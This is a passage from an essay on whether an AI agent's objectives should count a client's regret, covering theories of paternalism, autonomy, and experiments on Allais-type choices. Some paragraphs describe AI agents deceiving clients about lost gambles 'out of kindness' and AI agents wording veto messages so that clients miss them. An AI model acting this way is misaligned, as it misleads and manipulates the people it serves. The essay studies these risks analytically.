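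### Whether a safety motive is paternalistic

Designers who leave regret out of an AI's objectives to make it safer may say they are restraining the AI and not judging anyone's preferences. Whether this makes the exclusion non-paternalistic depends on what counts as paternalism.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin suggests that an act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will benefit that person. Protecting someone from harm counts as benefiting them, so a safety motive can easily satisfy the last condition. If the designer leaves regret out so that the AI will not deceive its clients, the clients benefit, just as motorcyclists benefit from a helmet law. The designer avoids the condition only by having some other aim, such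 as protecting the wider public from systems that have learned to deceive.

Dworkin also describes an "impure" kind of paternalism, which interferes with more people than it protects. If only 2% of clients would fall for an AI's reassurances, a designer who leaves everyone's regret out of the AI's objectives to protect that 2% also overrides the other 98%.

A defender can answer that a helmet law restricts motorcyclists, while leaving regret out restricts only the AI. Similarly, a hospital that forbids its doctors to accept gifts from drug companies protects its patients without interfering with them. This would be a good reply if the AI merely stopped lying, but the AI also takes the gamble for clients who would have refused it. The danger of manipulation is a reason not to reward the AI for changing clients' moods, but it is not a reason to choose 1B over 1A. The designer could withhold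 only that reward and still have the AI take the sure million, so leaving regret out altogether needs another reason. It may be that the more precise method is too hard to build, or that the designer thought regret was silly all along.

The philosopher Jonathan Quong defines paternalism by the attitude behind it, a negative judgement of the other person's ability to pursue their own interests. Sládeček applies this account to parents who want a child to eat healthy food. They might use force, offer rewards, or stop keeping junk food in the house, and any of these is paternalistic because the parents believe the child can't decide well alone. The safety-minded designer does fairly well by this test, because they distrust the AI rather than the client. They have to assume that clients can be fooled, but that isn't insulting, since nobody can see through a result that someone has hidden from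 them. It is more insulting to assume that a few soothing words would talk a client out of a considered refusal.

In *Recent Work on Paternalism*, Begon reviews doubts about defining paternalism by an insulting attitude. Everyone reasons badly at times, and noticing this need not be insulting. She also considers the view that distrust may be justified, but that respect for a person's autonomy should stop us from acting on it. Designers who believed that everyone, themselves included, could be manipulated would meet this standard if they still left the choice to the client.

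Seana Shiffrin's account of paternalism is the hardest for the designer to satisfy. As Thoma summarizes it, paternalism is wrong because it intrudes on what is rightfully the individual's to decide. Someone can substitute their own judgement for another person's without thinking that person incompetent or aiming at their good. Whether to risk a million dollars they could have for certain is plainly the client's own decision. If the AI takes 1B, the designer has decided for the client that their regret counts for nothing, and the client may reasonably object even if the designer did it for safety.

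Suppose three designers leave regret out of identical systems, one to improve clients' choices, another to prevent manipulation, and the third to save the effort of measuring regret. If the omission interferes with the client and the client has not agreed to it, the definitions give these results.

| Reason for leaving regret out | Dworkin | Quong | Shiffrin |
|---|---|---|---|
| To improve the client's choices | Paternalistic | Paternalistic | Paternalistic |
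| To prevent manipulation | Paternalistic if the aim is to protect the client | Mostly not | Paternalistic if the AI then settles the choice |
| To save effort | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic | Doubtful |

The last row is a case where avoiding the charge of paternalism is not enough. *Internal and External Paternalism* offers a definition that covers acts done with indifference to a person's values, but it still requires the act to be for the person's own good. A designer who didn't bother to ask about regret was not acting for the clients' good, so the definition doesn't apply. The designer still neglected them, and a client who lost a million dollars as a result has at least as much to complain about as one who was treated paternalistically.

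Motives are also often mixed. Dworkin asks whether his last condition is too strict, since a legislature may pass a law for paternalistic reasons even when other reasons would have been enough. A designer may likewise both worry about manipulation and think regret aversion foolish. One way to tell which motive explains the decision to leave regret out is to offer the designer a system that counts regret but gets no reward for managing it. A designer who cares only about manipulation should welcome it. One who still wants regret left out, when cost is not the obstacle, is probably correcting the client's preferences.

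Counting regret in an AI's objectives can also lead to paternalism. Dworkin mentions a doctor who tells a widow that her husband died instantly when in fact he died horribly. An AI that hides a lost gamble to spare the client's feelings does much the same. Williams and colleagues let some of their trained chatbots reason privately in writing before replying, and the chatbots almost always justified harmful behaviour by appealing to the user's well-being. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour. Still, a designer who leaves regret out for safety is right that an AI that counts it may deceive people and describe the deception as kindness.

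### Advising, acting and being overruled

What the AI is allowed to do also affects whether leaving something out of its objective interferes with anyone. An AI that only gives advice takes no options away. If it reports, as an accountant might, that the gamble is slightly better on money alone, the client can still weigh their own regret and take the million. But it is different if the AI calls the gamble "best for you" without mentioning what it left out. Dworkin counts withholding information that a person has a right to as a clear case of interference, and people who ask for advice about their own money have a strong claim to know what the advice ignores.

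Thoma would go further, because she thinks treatment can be paternalistic even if it leaves someone's liberty intact. A welfare office that hands out food instead of money leaves people with more than they had, but it may still show that it doesn't trust them to spend money well. Similarly, an AI adviser that tells a client it has disregarded their regret as irrational leaves them free to choose, but refuses to defer to them on a matter that is theirs to decide.

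An AI that acts for the client is harder to defend. Dworkin describes a father who doubts one child's sense with money, so he leaves that child's share to another child to spend in the first one's interest. This does not seem to be interference, since the first child had no claim to the inheritance. A firm could likewise say that its product does not interfere, because it owes nobody an AI that counts regret. But the sure million was already available to the client, who loses it when the AI takes 1B.

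What the client agreed to is therefore crucial. A client who tells the AI to make as much money as it can, knowing the odds, has asked for a narrow objective and cannot complain of getting one. But if the client only asked it to choose well, they agreed to let it choose, not to let it ignore their regret. On Dworkin's definition, their consent is missing even if they never object to the omission or know about it.

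Suppose the AI provisionally picks the gamble and sends the client a message giving them a day to overrule it. If the client would refuse the gamble and has a nine in ten chance of noticing the message, the gamble goes ahead only one time in ten. By the client's own reckoning, the gamble is 0.08 worse than the sure million, so the expected loss falls to 0.008. Using the day to check that the client understands the odds would also satisfy what Dworkin calls soft paternalism, which permits interference only to find out whether a person is acting knowingly and voluntarily. If a soft paternalist learns that the client understands the odds and still refuses, they have to accept the refusal.

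The designer must still decide what happens if the client doesn't answer. Hill (2007), in *Anti-Anti-Anti-Paternalism*, doubts that anyone can know what people "really want" apart from what they choose, but she accepts that default rules are unavoidable and influence what people do. So neither default is neutral. But if the client has already said they would refuse the gamble, taking the sure million at least follows something they said.

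Letting the client overrule the AI also brings back the motive for manipulation that the designer was trying to remove. An AI that counts only money loses 0.02 whenever a client rejects the gamble, so it does better if its message is easy to miss or makes taking the sure million sound timid. Giving the client no say would remove this motive, but that arrangement respects the client least. A designer who wants the client to have a real veto therefore has to withhold credit for the effect of the AI's messages on the client's decision. Under that rule, counting the client's regret would be as safe as leaving it out.

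## Letting the person decide whether their regret counts

A client with a veto can stop the AI from gambling, but someone else has already decided whether the AI's objective counts the client's regret. On the autonomy position, the client should make that decision too. They can tell the AI to give their regret a lot of weight, a little or none, and the AI should do as they say even if they decide badly. Defenders of this position have to explain why a bad decision should be binding. They also need a way for the AI to find out what the client has decided, which is harder than asking for a sentence or two of instructions.

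### A person's will and a person's good

*Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll, 2012) describes two patients who need an operation to insert a feeding tube. Bob understands the operation, thinks it isn't worth the risk and refuses. Carl also refuses, but he is confused about where he is and has wild suspicions about his doctor, so someone has to decide for him. That person may still decide against the operation, perhaps because forcing it on Carl would do him more harm than good.

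In that case neither man gets the tube, because neither wants it. But Carl's refusal counts as one part of what is good for him, and it happens to outweigh the rest. Groll calls a will that settles the matter this way substantially decisive. Bob's refusal is structurally decisive, meaning it works like an order and makes the doctor's view of his good irrelevant. If she told Bob she had decided against surgery because he didn't want it, he could fairly reply that it was never her decision.

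An AI that counts regret can make the same mistake as this doctor. Suppose it assigns the client's regret a penalty of 10 and therefore takes the sure million. The client gets what they wanted, but only because the AI's estimate was high enough. If the AI lowered its estimate to 1.5, it would take the gamble, even though the client had refused it in the same words. An AI that treated the client like Bob would take the sure million whatever its estimate. So describing outcomes richly enough to include regret doesn't guarantee that an AI will be respectful, because it can still treat the client's refusal as one more quantity to weigh.

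Groll also contrasts orders with claims about facts. A claim loses its force as the evidence against it grows, but an order can still bind someone who thinks it will do no good. When a client says "I'd be miserable for years", that is a forecast, and an AI with better evidence can dispute it. "Don't take the gamble" is an order. The AI can still argue with the client, just as Bob's doctor can try to change his mind, but it has to obey if it can't persuade the client.

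Having the authority to refuse something doesn't give a person the authority to demand it. Bob can't necessarily insist on an operation, since the doctor may have reasons against it that have nothing to do with Bob's good. Likewise, a firm may decline to place a client's bet because the law forbids it. But on this view, it may not decline only because it thinks the bet is bad for the client.

Most clients will never have wondered whether an AI's objective should count their regret, so the AI can't go against their will on the matter. Groll denies that this lets others do as they like. A doctor who operated on Bob before he knew he needed a tube would be treating him paternalistically, even though she wasn't acting against his wishes. Similarly, a designer can't treat clients' silence as permission.

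Groll uses two employers to examine why a person's bad decision should bind anyone else. Eleanor bans trans fats from the company cafeteria for her employees' good, although they all object. Zella introduces the same ban because her employees ask for it and she agrees that it would be good for them. Neither treats the employees' wishes as an order, yet only Eleanor seems to do wrong. Groll explains that she acts on the belief that people who are capable of sound judgement are failing to use it. A designer who leaves regret out of an AI's objectives on the grounds that clients give it too much weight is in Eleanor's position.

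Such beliefs are often true, however. Groll explains what it means to defer to someone, but he leaves open why it is wrong to act on a true belief instead. He thinks the answer depends on what makes autonomy valuable. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (2022) adds that Groll misidentifies the right that competent adults have in these cases.

### Wanting to be free of a desire

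A client can refuse the gamble and still wish they were the sort of person who would take it. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, holds that a desire is not by itself a reason to act. The person has to decide whether to accept the desire as their own or reject it. They give it some place among their priorities, however low, if they accept it, and none if they reject it.

He imagines feeling a sudden urge, from nowhere, to kill the son he loves. The urge gives him no reason at all to shoot, and it would be absurd to say that it gives him a weak reason that is outweighed by his stronger reasons for wanting his son alive.

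Regret aversion is much milder, but a client can take either attitude to it. One client may regard it as ordinary prudence, while another may see it as a leftover from an anxious childhood that has kept them from every good opportunity, and tell the AI to ignore it. For the second client, the AI should score the gamble at 1.02 and take it. An AI with the narrow objective would take the gamble for both clients, which would respect the second but disrespect the first.

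Clients who reject their fear of regret can still suffer when the regret comes. That is a serious objection when a designer corrects their preferences for them, but a much weaker one when they knew about the risk and chose to take it.

For Frankfurt, a desire can be a person's own without much reflection. People can accept a desire in weary resignation, and he thinks acceptance is mostly the default. An AI that knows only that its client is reluctant should therefore presume that the reluctance is the client's own. But Frankfurt also points out that a desire someone has rejected can still prevail by force, even though it has no authority. A client who has rejected their fear of regret may still refuse every gamble, and an AI that learned only from their choices would detect the fear but not that the client had rejected it.

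### When there is no time to ask

Sometimes an offer expires before the client can answer, and the AI has to act on what they would have said. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, asks when that is good enough. He compares two unconscious patients who need a blood transfusion to live. One would refuse it because needles terrify him, the other because she is a Christian Scientist. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the frightened man, but that treating the Christian Scientist is more troubling, even if both would drop their objections if they were fully rational. Her faith is central to who she is, while the man may regard his fear as something to get over.

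Enoch distinguishes two concerns within autonomy: nonalienation, which is about living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which is about having the last say. If his daughter won't pass him the salt because she worries about his health, she threatens none of his deep commitments, but how much salt he eats is still up to him. Hypothetical consent can answer the concern about nonalienation, because it can show what someone's commitments imply, but it cannot answer the concern about sovereignty, because a decision a person would have made in other circumstances is not one they made.

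When the AI can't reach the client, it should consider how their regret aversion fits with what else they care about. A client who has always refused to risk what their family already has is more like the Christian Scientist, whereas one who has spent years trying to stop dreading missed chances is more like the man with the needles. In the second case, the AI would be mostly justified in taking the gamble for them.

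Idealized preferences can guide an AI that is unable to ask the client. But once the client picks up the phone and says no, the AI can't justify overriding that answer by claiming that a better-informed version of the client would have agreed. Enoch is unsure whether a doctor may treat the frightened man against his will while he is awake, even though that man's life is at stake. Much less is at stake for the client, who can gain at most 0.02 from having a refusal of 1B overridden.

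Enoch also mentions an example by the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Correctly predicting that the colleague would say yes doesn't excuse taking the book. Clients may well feel the same resentment if an AI could have asked them before making a decision about a million dollars and didn't.

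### The objection that people choose too badly

In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) argues that this deference is misplaced. She thinks people reason so badly that their decisions often keep them from their own goals, and that advice and incentives do too little to help. She therefore wants governments to ban cigarettes, require people to save more and limit how much debt they can take on. She gives the example of someone who is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink, and won't listen to warnings. Any decent person would grab his arm, she argues, and many everyday mistakes are essentially like this one.

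She also doubts that anyone can separate informed choices, which we should respect, from uninformed ones, which we may correct. For example, motorcyclists who ride without a helmet have heard about the danger, but they only "sort of know" it. Her own test is whether an interference gives people more than it takes from them, and she counts its psychological burden as part of what it takes.

Her argument is strongest when a client refuses many gambles over a lifetime. A client who expects regret to leave them 10 units worse off, when it would really leave them 1.5 units worse off, loses 0.005 on average each time they refuse a gamble like 1B. If the losses simply added up, forty refusals would leave the client worse off by 0.2, a fifth of what the first million is worth to them. It sounds a little cold to call this respect when the client was pursuing goals they share with the AI and lost out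 because of a mistaken forecast.

Conly's test does not support interfering in the single choice between 1A and 1B, though. The gain of at most 0.02 is probably smaller than the annoyance of being overruled about a million dollars, and a client for whom regret would be a loss of 10 is worse off with the gamble anyway. Conly wants to save people from things that are gravely bad for them, and receiving a million dollars is not gravely bad.

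Conly is also writing about laws. She answers the worry about tyranny by saying that everyone shares these weaknesses in reasoning, so they give no group a claim to rule another, and that an elected government should make the rules. An AI firm's clients did not elect its designers. And an AI that never misreads a probability doesn't share that weakness, so her appeal to shared weaknesses no longer keeps the argument from justifying rule by the few. Someone could accept her case for compulsory saving and still object to a private firm that quietly corrects its customers.

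Her favourite example also supports letting the person decide. She says most smokers probably wish they didn't smoke. In Frankfurt's terms, they have rejected the desire, so taking away their cigarettes helps them do what they really want. The example offers much less support for overriding a client who has thought about their regret aversion and accepts it.

Under the autonomy position, some clients will still knowingly stay poorer for decades. How far its defenders must accept this depends on why they value autonomy. If an autonomous life is better for the person who lives it, as Enoch holds in a later article, then autonomy is one good among others, and a large enough loss could outweigh it. Groll's claim about authority makes no such exception for large losses, but he has not fully defended it. In most choices that people hand to an AI, the loss is too small for the difference between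 these views to matter.

### Telling an AI or showing it

A person can tell an AI what they want or let it study their past choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared these methods in an online experiment with 267 American adults. Each participant first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, five were hard, and six tested for Allais-type patterns or their reverse. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them, and could look back at their earlier choices while writing.

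Ellis and Huang gave the 13 choices to one agent and the written instructions to another, both running on Claude Opus 4.5. Each agent then chose from 13 new pairs, and so did the person, who didn't know that their answers would be used to test the agents. Each person's bonus could come from their own choices or from an agent's, so they had a reason to take the task seriously.

The agent with the past choices matched 74% of the person's new choices, and the agent with the instructions matched 71%. The difference is statistically significant but small, less than half a question out of 13. An agent that knew nothing about the person matched 65%, so the instructions added six points and the past choices added nine. A standard economic formula fitted to the same past choices matched 75%, so a more capable AI might not predict much better from them.

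Two of the 13 choices were enough for the agent to match the written instructions, if both were hard or both were Allais-type. Two easy choices gave only 68%, since almost everyone answers those the same way.

The instructions did worse mainly because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote a description of each person from the same 13 choices, an agent using the description matched 73%. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's own instructions averaged 239. People used the words "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, and Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people did. Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and got similar results, except that an agent using its descriptions matched only 71%.

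People who made Allais-type choices were harder to predict. Ellis and Huang counted how many of four such patterns, ordinary or reversed, each person showed. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed none. With each additional pattern, the agent that had the instructions did 4.1 points worse and the agent that had the choices did 2.6 points worse, possibly because these people have more to describe. Someone who fits expected utility theory only has to convey how much they value money, while others must also convey how they treat probabilities. Someone who fears regret would also have to convey what they expect to find out afterwards.

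The experiment does not show how well either agent handles regret itself. Ellis and Huang measured intelligence, patience and overconfidence, among other things, but not regret. They also replaced the sure prize in the new set's Allais-type pairs with a 95% chance of it, so the agents had to predict those choices without the certain prize that matters so much in 1A.

Each person also had to pick one of the agents to choose for them. Among people for whom one agent did better than the other, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. Most (82%) picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came from wrong expectations.

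A client who is wrong about which agent predicts them better has made a factual mistake. A designer can test both agents and tell the client the result. Conly could add the mistake to her evidence that people are poor judges of what serves them, but it doesn't show that the client is also wrong about whether their regret should matter.

### What a record of choices leaves out

An agent that learns to match someone's choices also learns to match their mistakes. Suppose a client has refused three good gambles, one because they dreaded the regret, another because they misread 1% as 10%, and the last because they wanted to go to bed. An agent that learns from a record of these refusals, without the reasons, will refuse a fourth gamble and score a perfect match if the client misreads the odds again. Li (2026) makes the general point in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that people's circumstances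 or uncertainty can lead them to act in ways that don't reflect what they value.

So the better predictor is not always the better guide to what a client has decided. A client can write, even clumsily, "I know I always refuse these, and I'd like you to stop me", but can't convey that through past choices. If Groll is right, such an instruction also has an authority that a record of habits lacks.

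When a person's instructions conflict with their habits, which one an AI system follows currently depends on the model. Ellis and Huang took the questions on which their two agents disagreed and gave another agent both the written instructions and the information about habits. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. They think this fits the companies' training methods, because Anthropic's approach explicitly prioritizes the goals a user states, while OpenAI's reliance on human feedback does not do so in the same way. At that rate, a client who tells GPT-5.4 to ignore their regret has about an even chance that it will do so when their habits point the other way. Developers ought to decide deliberately which source takes priority and tell clients what they decided.

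### Designs for asking

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), addresses the wider question of whose attitude to risk an AI agent should follow. It distinguishes proxy agents, which copy their user's attitude, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude the developer fixes or tightly limits. Similarly, a personal assistant works on whatever terms the client agrees to, while professional standards limit what a lawyer will do for any client.

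On the autonomy position, an AI that decides whether to risk a client's million should be a proxy. An off-the-shelf tool is acceptable if the client knows what it leaves out and can easily use something else. But even a good proxy may not account for regret. Clatterbuck and colleagues focus on the caution Buchak describes, which gives extra weight to the worst results. An AI could learn that its client is cautious in this way without learning whether they would still be cautious if they would never find out what they had missed.

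Some later work tries to infer people's attitudes instead of asking about them. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, had two small language models guess the risk attitudes of 400 invented investors from short descriptions of their lives. One model labelled 94.5% of the women risk-averse, compared with 24.5% of the men. On a harder task with a series of gambles, both models treated men and women almost identically. Liu and colleagues then trained the models to behave more consistently with each investor's label, but the labels came from the same kind of guess. Averages like these may be accurate for a population, but they can't show what a particular client has decided. A woman who wants her AI to ignore regret would first have to overcome its assumption that women are risk-averse.

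Asking costs the client some time and attention. The running example gives an idea of when it is worth it. Suppose that some clients want the AI to count a regret of 10 and the others want it to ignore regret. Scoring each result by the client's own standard gives:

| | Client who wants regret counted | Client who wants it ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always gamble | 0.92 | 1.02 |
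| Ask, then do as they say | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Gambling for a client who wants regret counted lowers the score by 0.08, while taking the sure million for a client who doesn't lowers it by only 0.02. If the AI must act without asking, the sure million is therefore the better default as long as more than one client in five wants regret counted. Asking helps most when the share is exactly one in five, raising the average score by 0.016. That is 1.6% of what the first million is worth to the client, easily enough to justify a phone call. For a choice between two phone contracts the gain would be tiny, and a client who got a call about every such choice would soon switch the AI off.

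A default that the client can change suits these small choices, provided the client can see what changing it does. Ellis and Huang's subjects had to guess which agent would predict them better, and they guessed badly. An example is easier to judge, so the AI could say that it would take the sure million under one setting and the gamble under the other, and describe how ticket 1 would turn out in each case.

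For larger choices, the AI could draft a statement from the client's record and ask the client to correct it. A draft might read, "You usually turn down good odds when you could have had something certain. Should I do the same for you, or would you rather I didn't?" The record provides detail that people struggle to put into words, but the client has the authority to decide whether the AI should follow it. The AI could lead the client by how it words the draft, so its training should not reward it for getting either answer over the other.

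Asking only once, when the client signs up, takes little effort and lets them decide calmly. But a client who tells the AI in January to ignore their regret may panic in June when the choice is real. In Frankfurt's terms, the June refusal could be the rejected fear taking over or a change of mind, and the AI can't easily tell which. It can remind the client what they said in January and why. If they still refuse, Enoch's point about sovereignty favours the decision they are making now. The possible losses also favour it, because gambling despite a sincere refusal loses four times as much as giving in to a passing panic.

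## Do people stand by their regret aversion when they reflect?

A client who refuses the gamble may still refuse after thinking it over for a month, or may decide that refusing was silly. If most people drop their regret aversion on reflection, an AI that ignores regret is giving its clients what they would eventually have asked for. If most people keep it, a designer who calls it a mistake needs some other reason for saying so. People can think hard and still be wrong, so reflection isn't conclusive, but anyone who appeals to idealized preferences has to care what people want after reflecting.

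### Savage, Markowitz and the parents

Savage first made his Allais choices at a conference in Paris in 1952, when Allais put the problem to him, and later revised them to fit his own principle. He wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error", a remark that Nielsen and Rehbeck quote at the start of *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). He granted that preferences are subjective and can't be wrong in the ordinary sense, but thought they could be wrong in a subtler one. Allais, by contrast, thought a reasonable person could keep both answers. Mongin's *The Allais paradox* (2019) emphasizes that Allais meant the problem as an argument about "the rational man", not about the mistakes real people make.

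Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for showing how to find the best mix of investments for a given level of risk. In 1998 the journalist Jason Zweig reported in *Money* magazine how Markowitz had invested his own pension contributions in the early 1950s. He had pictured his grief if shares soared and he owned none, or if they crashed and he owned nothing else. To limit his future regret, he split the money evenly between shares and bonds. Few people understood the calculation he skipped better than he did, so ignorance can't explain his choice. But he told the story more than forty years later, so it is weak evidence of what he thought at the time.

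Unlike Savage and Markowitz, who were choosing for themselves, parents who turn down a vaccine because they fear regret are choosing for a child. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevented it but sometimes killed children. Many people would accept the vaccine only if its death rate was well below 10 in 10,000, often around 5. A parent with a limit of 5 would refuse a vaccine that kills 6, which raises the child's risk of dying by 4 in 10,000. One explanation is that parents expect to blame themselves more for a death they caused than for one they failed to prevent. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb disputed the finding in 2003, after seeing little sign of a bias against vaccinating in their own studies. They also found that expected regret could lead people to vaccinate.

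Even if a parent stands by their fear of regret after long reflection, that doesn't show that the child should bear the risk. An AI advising on the vaccine can count the parent's regret as a harm to the parent, but only a great deal of regret would outweigh even a small danger to the child's life. The running example is simpler because the client who refuses 1B gives up their own money.

### Hearing the other side

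In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would change their minds as Savage had. They gave people a version of the Allais choices, showed them an argument against the choices they had made, and asked them to choose again. Even then, the most common pattern was to break the sure-thing principle. But only 29 people took part, and the money was imaginary.

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites a more recent repetition of the experiment as confirming the result. This repetition had 147 participants and paid them according to their choices. One ticket out of 100 determined the payout for each choice, and tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever option people took. At first, 87 people followed the sure-thing principle and 60 broke it. The 60 then read an argument for following it, and the 87 read Allais's argument for breaking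 it.

When they chose again, 32 of the 60 who had read Savage's argument (53%) switched to following the principle, and 31 of the 87 who had read Allais's (36%) switched to the Allais pattern. Two more of the 87 switched to the reverse pattern, taking the gamble in the first pair and the safer option in the second. The number of people breaking the principle therefore went from 60 to 61, or about 41% both times. People were not simply obeying the experimenter, because then the two arguments should have worked equally well.

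However, half of the 32 people Savage's argument converted had started with the reverse pattern, which nobody seems to have a good argument for. Among those who started with the Allais pattern, 16 switched to consistent choices and 17 kept the pattern. So the argument was only moderately successful against the pattern that Allais had defended. Another 31 people adopted that pattern after reading a few sentences in its favour. An AI that helps its clients reflect could produce either result by choosing which argument to show them, so it ought to show both.

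But the 17 probably weren't standing by regret aversion. The same ticket determined the outcome of both options, so anyone who saw it could work out what they had missed, and they had nothing to regret if the ticket was numbered 26 to 100. Regret theory's formula then predicts the same choice in both pairs, as it did in the running example when the person could see the ticket. Disappointment or a liking for safety would better explain their choices, unless they felt some regret that the formula leaves out.

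### Choosing a rule before choosing a lottery

Nielsen and Rehbeck studied what people thought of the axioms before showing them any particular lottery. They recruited 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, and used coloured circles to stand for unknown lotteries. For each of six axioms, people decided whether to have a choice made for them according to the rule or to make it themselves. The decision could affect their earnings, and 83% chose to have the independence axiom applied.

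People might accept any rule an experimenter offers, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom. Only 14% accepted the opposite of independence. Everyone then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the axioms, and 75% of the people who had wanted to follow independence broke it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict and let them change their lottery choices, drop the axiom, do both, or do nothing.

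In the 96 conflicts over independence, people changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom 34% of the time and dropped the axiom 16% of the time. In 47% of the conflicts they left both as they were, still wanting a rule that their choices broke. Across all six axioms, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in only 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations can be mistakes by people's own standards, but they are careful not to say that violations are mistakes in general.

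Their results for independence are weaker than that conclusion suggests. In an online follow-up with 500 people, they tested only independence and its opposite. In 31% of conflicts, people who had accepted independence and broken it changed their lottery choices to fit it. The rate was the same for people who had accepted the opposite rule, which hardly anyone could want on reflection. Some of them were probably just making their answers consistent, or trusting a rule they didn't fully understand.

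The follow-up also tested how well people resist a tempting wrong answer. People with below-average scores changed their lottery choices about twice as often as they dropped independence (36% vs. 17%), while people with above-average scores changed their choices about as often as they dropped independence (27% vs. 30%). This is only a correlation, but it is some evidence against the expectation that clear thinkers side with Savage.

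Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original laboratory data one axiom at a time. People corrected their choices to fit the real axiom clearly more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six axioms. One was transitivity, which rules out circular preferences, and the other requires that adding a third option not change which of the first two a person picks. They then tested this second axiom on 451 new people. On average, those who had accepted the axiom and broken it corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for its opposite. The difference is real but much smaller than in the original laboratory data, where the same calculation gives about 71% and 17%. These results don't show that people regard breaking independence, the axiom at stake in the Allais choices, as a mistake.

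### Lotteries that make regret visible

Nielsen and Rehbeck listed each lottery's prizes and their probabilities without saying how the two lotteries were connected. People who took one lottery could not tell what the other would have paid, so they had little chance to think about regret. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) made this comparison possible in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. In their main experiment, 237 people at the University of Bonn could see what each lottery would pay on every ticket when choosing between them.

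They tested transitivity and three other axioms. Dominance requires a person to choose one lottery over another if its chance of paying at least a given amount is higher for some amount and lower for none. Consistency requires them to treat two lotteries alike if both offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. Branch independence requires that, if two lotteries share a prize with the same probability, replacing it in both with the same new prize does not change which lottery the person prefers.

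Herweg and colleagues offered each axiom as a "choice assistant" that could choose on the person's behalf. They avoided the word "rule" because they worried that German students would feel obliged to follow one. They explained each assistant with examples about ice cream and let people accept it or choose for themselves. Everyone then made 20 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to €60. One of these choices, which tests dominance, looks like this:

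| | Tickets 1–18 | Tickets 19–38 | Tickets 39–80 | Tickets 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | nothing | €30 | €9 | nothing |
| L2 | €9 | €9 | nothing | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. L1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and L2 only 38%, so L1 is better by any standard based only on prizes and probabilities. L1 is worth €9.78 on average, compared with €9.42 for L2. An AI with a narrow objective would always take L1.

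But anyone who takes L1 and draws one of the last 20 tickets gets nothing and can see that they missed €30. The most they can miss with L2 is €21. Suppose regret grows with the square of the amount missed, and missing €30 feels as bad as losing €9. Missing €21 then costs €4.41 and missing €9 costs €0.81, which gives these scores:

- L1: 9.78 − 0.18 × 0.81 − 0.20 × 9 = 7.83
- L2: 9.42 − 0.20 × 4.41 − 0.42 × 0.81 = 8.20

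This person does better with L2, and would as long as missing €30 felt worse than losing about €4.50. If regret were proportional to the amount missed, the ranking would again stay the same.

The choices that test branch independence are closer to the Allais paradox. People first chose between €15 for certain and a lottery that paid €24 with 30% probability, €15 with 50% and nothing with 20%. The second choice replaced the 50% chance of €15 that both options share with nothing, which left a 50% chance of €15 against a 30% chance of €24. Herweg and colleagues arranged the tickets so that the two remaining prizes never fell on the same one. A person who turned down the €24 lottery in the second choice could therefore get nothing and see that they missed €24, whereas in the first choice they would still have had €15. With the same regret as before, regret theory does predict an Allais-like pattern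 here, because the certain €15 scores higher in the first choice (14.76 against 14.25) and the €24 lottery scores higher in the second (6.08 against 5.77).

### Who kept their choices

Herweg and colleagues then showed people their choices again, together with what each assistant would have chosen. Everyone could revise everything, even people who had never accepted an assistant or whose choices already agreed with it. If someone broke an axiom at first but ended up accepting and following it, the researchers classified the violation as a mistake. They classified it as intentional if the person was still breaking the axiom at the end and did not want the assistant. They set aside other cases, such as someone who wanted the assistant but kept breaking its axiom.

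| Axiom | Accepted the assistant at first | Broke the axiom at first | People who broke it intentionally | People who broke it by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83% | 52% | 34 | 41 |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 30 | 11 |
| Consistency | 54% | 40% | 45 | 15 |
| Branch independence | 40% | 40% | 58 | 6 |

Of the 240 clear cases, 167 (70%) were intentional. People were most willing to correct their violations of dominance, the axiom they had liked best at the start. For branch independence, where the choices resemble 1A and 2B, almost ten people stood by their violation for each one who took it back.

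Herweg and colleagues also classified people by their choices on all four axioms together. Twenty-six people never broke any axiom, 26 corrected every violation, 55 stood by every violation, and the other 130 behaved in mixed or unclear ways. They report the 55 as about 52% of the people they could classify, which makes rejecting at least one axiom sound like the majority view, but the 55 are 23% of everyone in the main experiment.

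### Why the studies disagree

The two experiments differ in several ways that pushed each toward the result it found. Nielsen and Rehbeck, in Ohio, offered people each axiom alongside its absurd opposite, which makes the axiom look sensible. They also told people that their choices were inconsistent with an axiom they had picked, while Herweg and colleagues, in Bonn, only told people what the assistant would have done. In Ohio people revised each conflict separately, whereas in Bonn they saw all their choices for an axiom on one screen, so someone who had broken it twice could take that as a reason to reject it.

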